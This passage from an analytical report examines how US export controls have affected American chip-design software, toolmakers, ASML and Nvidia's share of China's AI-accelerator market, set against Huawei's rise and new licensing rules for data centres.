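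American firms also still dominate design software. In 2021 Nikkei Asia put the share of a few US-based vendors at 90%. Fuller's figure for 2018 was 73%, and the difference probably reflects different definitions of the market. A manager at Empyrean, the largest Chinese vendor, said asking it to replace the American leaders was "like coming to carmakers and asking to build rockets". In the third paper in the design-out series, Reinsch and Altynay Junusova (2025) found a slow decline in the American share, but ranked design-out below labour shortages and poor enforcement as a threat to US economic security. By then, a trade group for design-software companies had joined the funders.

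### American tools built abroad

China's imports of chipmaking equipment reached a record $51.1 billion in 2025, but the share that came from the United States had fallen from 23% in 2016 to 9%, according to Silverado's *China's Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment (SME) Imports Hit Record Levels in 2025* (2026). Trade statistics record where a machine ships from, and American companies have been shipping more of theirs from other countries, so the drop is not a reliable measure of their market share in China.

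Allen compared sales of chipmaking equipment to China by the three big American toolmakers, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, with exports of such equipment from the United States to China. The companies' sales were 1.1 times US exports in 2016, 1.6 times in 2021 and 3.1 times in 2024. KLA and Applied Materials have been expanding in Singapore, which now exports more equipment to China than the United States does, and Lam has built its largest factory in Malaysia.

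Industry sources told Allen that companies first moved production abroad largely as a legal way to avoid controls that applied only to goods leaving the United States. The October 2022 rules blocked much of this avoidance by covering American-origin equipment wherever it was located. More recently, Chinese customers have required toolmakers to ship from outside the United States and keep American citizens out of the supply chain.

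Allen's ratios allow a rough correction to the import figures. Multiplying 23% by 1.1 gives American companies about 25% of China's imported tools in 2016, and multiplying 9% by 3.1 gives about 28% in 2025, if the 2024 ratio still held. The two data sets don't match exactly, so American companies may have lost a modest share to Japanese or Dutch rivals, but the estimates show no sign of a collapse. The United States lost factory work, but its companies kept most of their share of foreign suppliers' sales to China, even as the growth of domestic toolmakers reduced their share of the whole Chinese market.

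The three American toolmakers' sales also grew faster in China than in the rest of the world every year from 2016 to 2024. Allen attributes this largely to Chinese chipmakers buying ahead of the next round of controls. If so, some of those sales would otherwise have come in later years, and they are weak evidence that Chinese customers still want American machines. Toolmakers told Whitney and colleagues that their Chinese sales would have grown much faster without design-out, but revenue figures alone cannot confirm or refute this.

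### ASML and the allied controls

The Dutch company ASML makes about 83% of the world's lithography machines and is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which the most advanced chips require. Under American pressure, the Netherlands has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019, but ASML could still sell China its older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. The United States restricted its own toolmakers in October 2022. The Netherlands and Japan took months to follow, and Chinese firms used the time to stockpile Dutch and Japanese equipment, according to CEPA.

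Both countries adopted controls in 2023 that were weaker than the American ones. Whitney and colleagues explain that neither country has a close equivalent of the Entity List and that both still let their engineers service machines inside Chinese plants. ASML's Chinese business grew rapidly. China provided 49% of its machine revenue in the first half of 2024 and 41% for the full year, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *ASML* (2026). China also bought most of the immersion machines, ASML's most capable DUV type, that the company sold that year.

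No American company makes lithography machines comparable to ASML's, so few of ASML's sales to China can have replaced American ones, even though people often cite them as backfill. These sales matter more for the strength of the controls, because a Chinese plant needs lithography to make use of its other tools. Tokyo Electron of Japan is a better example of backfill, since it competes directly with all three American toolmakers. The House Select Committee on the CCP, which obtained sales data from the companies, found that non-US toolmakers substantially increased their revenue from restricted Chinese firms as the United States tightened controls on American toolmakers. The committee's figure combines ASML and Tokyo Electron, so it doesn't show how much of the increase was backfill.

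China's share of ASML's revenue fell to 33% in 2025, and the company expects about 20% in 2026. Tighter rules, earlier stockpiling and sales growth elsewhere probably all contributed. AI has raised demand for EUV machines, and ASML expects its total sales to grow by 36% in 2026. Still, its machine sales to China more than doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to 蕃新聞's *ASML對陸設備銷售暴增109％ 美國加碼出口管制難阻中國半導體擴產* (2026).

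The ban on EUV machines has held China back the most. Huawei and its partner SiCarrier have patented a way to make advanced chips without them, using older DUV machines and repeated etching to draw finer lines. This method may allow 5-nanometre chips, but analysts doubt that it can produce much smaller ones. Chinese scientists have also reportedly built an EUV machine with help from former ASML engineers and parts from old ASML machines.

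The US Congress is considering the MATCH Act, which would further restrict ASML's DUV sales. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, says the act would speed up the development of Chinese rivals, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times. Chief executive Christophe Fouquet argues that Chinese customers have little motive to develop substitutes as long as they can buy from ASML. ASML has a large business to protect, but YMTC's managers reasoned similarly when they kept buying American machines. The House committee wants a countrywide ban on selling China all but the oldest equipment. It replies that Beijing already gives the industry such high priority that Chinese toolmakers may be unable to absorb any more money.

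## Nvidia, Huawei and the market for AI chips in China

Chinese chipmakers kept buying American tools while they tried out domestic ones. Chinese buyers of AI accelerators, the processors that train and run AI models, have done much the same with Nvidia's chips, but the US and Chinese governments keep changing which chips they may buy.

### Four years of changing rules

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that combined high processing speed with fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded by selling versions with slower links in China. The United States tightened the rules a year later (BIS 2023), and Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to meet the new limits. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for the H20 as well, then reversed that decision in July. Beijing in turn urged Chinese technology companies to avoid the H20, according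 to TrendForce's *Chinese Firms Reportedly Raise Domestic AI Chip Budget Share*.

Late in 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a much stronger chip. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the terms from 15 January. BIS had presumed it would refuse such licences, but it would now judge applications individually for chips below two limits, one on memory bandwidth and one on "total processing performance" (TPP). TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, and the limit is 21,000. The H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

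The exporter also had to certify that American customers would not wait longer for their orders, and that China would receive no more than half as many units as US customers had received. An independent American laboratory had to test the chips. The easier review covered only exports from the United States, so H200s made in Taiwan had to pass through the US first, where the government collected a 25% tariff on them.

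Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but in July the Commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of chips had arrived, as Quaggin reported in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026). On 17 November Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper family, which includes the H200, in the quarter ending 25 October, but was no longer shipping them. Kress did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

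A day earlier, BIS had released its rule on chips for data centres that serve Chinese companies. Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) describes the rule as an attempt to stop Chinese companies from getting around the ban on the best chips by renting them in foreign data centres. The licence requirement applies once a data centre, or a group of linked data centres, provides these companies with more than 12 million TPP of computing power, equivalent to about 760 H200s. According to Morrison Foerster, data centres that already provide such companies with significant computing power have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence.

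The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer qualifies for an exclusion and is headquartered in the United States. BIS will take comments until 19 January 2027, so the details may change.

### How much of the market has Nvidia lost?

Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, said the company had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). He did not define the market or give a date for the figure.

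Nvidia shipped 2.2 million of about 4 million cards in 2025 and Chinese companies shipped 1.65 million, according to figures from the research firm IDC in Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026). TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) covers the first half of 2026. TMTPost's *Nvidia Share of China AI‑Chip Market to Shrink to 8% by 2026* (2025) reported much lower forecasts for Nvidia from the research and brokerage firm Bernstein.

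| Estimate | Period | Nvidia | Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang | Before the controls | About 95% | Not given |
| Bernstein, December 2025 | 2024 | 66% | Not given |
| Bernstein, December 2025 | 2025 | 54% | Not given |
| Bernstein, as reported in June 2026 | 2025 | About 40% | About 40% |
| IDC, units shipped | 2025 | 55% | About 20% |
| IDC, units shipped | First half of 2026 | 34% | 28% |
| Bernstein forecast | 2026 | 8% | About 50% |

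Based on IDC's count, Bernstein's forecast of Nvidia's market share in 2026 looks far too low. Nvidia shipped 678,000 accelerators in the first half of the year. If the whole market stays at about 4 million units, those shipments alone would give Nvidia 17% for the year. The forecast could be closer on another measure, such as revenue. Bernstein also cut its estimate of Nvidia's 2025 share from 54% to about 40%, so even that figure is uncertain.

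A count of units gives a weak chip the same weight as a powerful one. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, reported in July that domestic chips had passed half the market. The same month, TrendForce described a Bloomberg survey in which executives at Chinese companies said domestic products made up only 30% of their accelerator spending and expected it to be 46% over the next year. The two figures are compatible if American chips cost more apiece, though the surveyed companies may not be typical.

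It is also unclear which chips make up Nvidia's 34% share. According to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), IDC does not name the products or say whether it counts the B200 and B300, newer chips that the United States bars from China. Licensed H200s can account for very little of the share, since hardly any had arrived by mid-July. The rest could be older or weaker models, or smuggled chips. If IDC counted smuggled chips, part of Nvidia's share is evidence that the export controls are being evaded.

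Nvidia's shipments still fell by 44% from a year earlier, or about 530,000 units. Huawei's rose by at most 270,000, to 572,000, making up no more than about half of the drop. Most of the smaller Chinese suppliers also grew.

### What happened when Washington allowed the H200

The H200 licences are a partial test of the claim that Nvidia lost its Chinese market because of US controls. If the controls were the only obstacle, sales should have recovered once Washington relaxed them.

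Instead, Beijing restricted imports. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the first deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent in August. James understood that each buyer had US permission for up to 100,000 chips, but buyers had to keep most of them outside the mainland. By November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Reuters reported that about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing's approval.

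The figure of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. If the $2.4 billion had paid for all of them, each would have cost $4,000, a small fraction of an H200's price. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of the chips as sales to China, or the count is too high.

Chinese companies evidently wanted H200s, since Beijing was rationing imports of them. Most of the de-Americanization came from the Chinese government rather than from customers. The government was also creating demand for domestic chips. Khaleej Times reported that many local governments that built computing centres in 2025 were under implicit instructions to "buy Chinese". TrendForce reported a national plan to spend about two trillion yuan ($294 billion) on data centres over five years, with domestic companies expected to supply at least 80% of the core technology.

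Huang could reply that the controls led Beijing to act this way. Nvidia dominated the Chinese market before 2022, even though China had pursued self-sufficiency in chips for years, and Beijing had turned to promoting Huawei by the time Huang won permission to sell the H200. But before 2022 Beijing also had no domestic accelerator good enough to promote. The controls clearly made Nvidia an unreliable supplier by 2026 and probably helped Huawei become a usable one sooner, but one episode cannot show how much of Beijing's policy they explain.

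The licences also did not restore the market of 2021. Buyers faced a tariff and intrusive conditions, the US government could reverse its policy again, and Nvidia's best chips remained off limits. After the first deliveries, Nvidia still forecast no data-centre revenue from China, as Stan reported in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026).

### Does lost revenue reduce American research?

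Huang argued that giving up China was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). One version of the argument is that designing a chip costs much the same however many are sold, so higher sales fund more research. A company that loses China therefore has less money for research, and its Chinese rival has more.

In 2025 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, modelled an extreme case in which American chip companies lost the whole Chinese market. It estimated that they would lose $77 billion in sales in the first year, and that South Korean, European, Taiwanese and Japanese companies would each gain more of those sales than Chinese companies would. In the model, then, mostly non-Chinese companies replace the American suppliers. ITIF also assumed that Washington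 would not use the foreign direct product rule to stop them. Using the rule would leave more of the demand to Chinese suppliers, or leave it unmet, but would not restore American companies' sales.

ITIF's result does not apply well to AI accelerators. Its model covers all kinds of chips, including memory, where South Korean companies are strong. In accelerators, Nvidia's main rivals in China are Chinese, so Huawei and its domestic competitors would take most of the sales Nvidia loses.

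Nvidia's research spending has more than tripled since before the controls, which gives little support to the idea that they have deprived it of research funds. In the financial year that ended in January 2022, before the controls, Nvidia had revenue of $27 billion and spent $5.3 billion on research and development. Four years later it had revenue of $216 billion and spent more than $18 billion. Its Chinese revenue also grew at first, from $7 billion in the year to January 2022 to $17 billion in the year to January 2025, but China's share of the total fell from 26% to 13%.

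Nvidia's research spending might have grown even faster with free access to China. Huang has valued the Chinese market for AI chips at $50 billion a year. If Nvidia had won all of it and spent its usual 9% or so on research, its research budget would have been some $4 billion a year larger. But Nvidia already had enough money to spend about $34 billion on buying back its own shares in the year to January 2025, more than two and a half times its research budget. Because manufacturing capacity was limited, it could also sell elsewhere many of the chips that it couldn't sell to China.

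Nvidia and the AI boom are both unusual, so Nvidia's experience may not apply to other American suppliers. The suppliers in the New York Fed study did not replace their lost Chinese customers within three years, and a toolmaker that makes a large share of its sales in China would have more reason than Nvidia to cut research.

Huang's argument also applies to software. Nvidia's position rests partly on the enormous amount of software written for its chips. If Chinese developers have to work with Huawei's chips, they will improve Huawei's software, which could help Huawei sell its chips abroad. Nvidia's revenue doesn't measure this risk, and the damage might take years to appear.

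### Huawei's performance and supply

Analysts told the Associated Press that Huawei's most advanced commercial chips, the Ascend 950 series, are roughly comparable to Nvidia's H200 by some measures. But their announced raw speed is about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, half the H200's. Nvidia began shipping the H200 in 2024 and has since released faster generations, so Huawei is about two years behind even if the two are comparable.

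Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking thousands of them into clusters. This design-around works as long as Huawei has enough chips and its customers have enough electricity.

Output has grown faster than Washington expected. In June 2025 Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 Ascend chips that year, but IDC counted 812,000 shipped. Old stock may explain part of the gap. Gregory Allen of CSIS wrote in 2025 that Huawei had obtained more than two million Ascend dies, the pieces of silicon that do the processing, which TSMC had made despite the controls. Chips built from those dies count as Chinese in the market figures, although a Taiwanese factory made their most important part with American tools.

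The November 2026 rule is meant to prevent a repeat. BIS had already told foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, to presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is a restricted data-centre chip. According to Morrison Foerster, the new rule gives foundries fewer ways to overcome that presumption.

Memory is another constraint. An accelerator needs high-bandwidth memory to feed it data, and the United States has restricted sales of this memory to China since December 2024. Huawei says it has developed its own for the Ascend 950, so its output now depends partly on how much of that memory it can get made. An industry analyst told the Associated Press in June 2026 that demand for AI chips in China still exceeded supply.

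Domestic chips have made more progress in running finished models than in training new ones, which is more demanding. ByteDance has reportedly discussed buying chips from the Chinese start-up Iluvatar CoreX to run models. In January 2026 the Chinese developer Zhipu released an image generator that it said it had trained entirely on Huawei hardware. But Li reported that Nvidia still dominates the training of the most advanced models, even though domestic chips make up more than half the market. A strong Chinese model is poor evidence that China no longer needs American chips, because its developer may have trained it on Nvidia chips bought earlier, rented abroad or smuggled.

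Marco Macchiavelli, a co-author of the New York Fed study, and Navin Girishankar and Matt Borman of CSIS have debated whether export controls erode the American lead or delay China in catching up. Controls can do both, by slowing China now and strengthening its suppliers later. For AI chips, the evidence for delay is stronger so far. China has too few accelerators and its best are about two years behind, while the company that lost the most Chinese business has more than tripled its research spending. The argument that controls erode the lead depends mainly on how Huawei uses its protected home market, where it has held a large share for only a year or two.

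### Buyers outside China

Export controls on other countries could spread de-Americanization beyond China. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. Close allies could have bought chips fairly freely, while most other countries would have faced limits on quantity. Critics warned that those countries would turn to Huawei.

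The diffusion rule was never really tested, because BIS announced in May 2025, after protests from industry and partner governments, that it would not enforce it. BIS formally removed most of the rule in November 2026. It had clarified in guidance that May that foreign branches of Chinese companies still needed licences, because that requirement predated the rule.

The new licence requirements for five countries bring the problem back on a smaller scale. A Malaysian data-centre operator may now have to wait for a licence that an American competitor in the same city doesn't need. If it serves Chinese customers, it may have to choose between them and its supply of Nvidia chips. Either difficulty gives it a reason to consider Huawei.

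But switching to Huawei would not free the operator from US rules. When BIS dropped the diffusion rule in May 2025, it also warned that using Ascend chips could violate US export controls, since Huawei had probably designed or made them with American technology. Buyers of Ascend chips, unlike buyers of ITAR-free satellites, therefore cannot assume that they have left US jurisdiction. Huawei also has few chips to spare while Chinese demand exceeds supply.

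Clear cases of buyers outside China abandoning American accelerators because of the controls are hard to find. The best-known possible case dates from May 2025, when a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project with 3,000 Ascend chips. The minister's office withdrew the statement a day later. In November 2026, a few days before Washington imposed the new licence requirements, Malaysia said it was investigating whether companies had re-exported American chips from its territory. According to the Associated Press, its trade ministry said the country would not let itself "be used to get around export controls".
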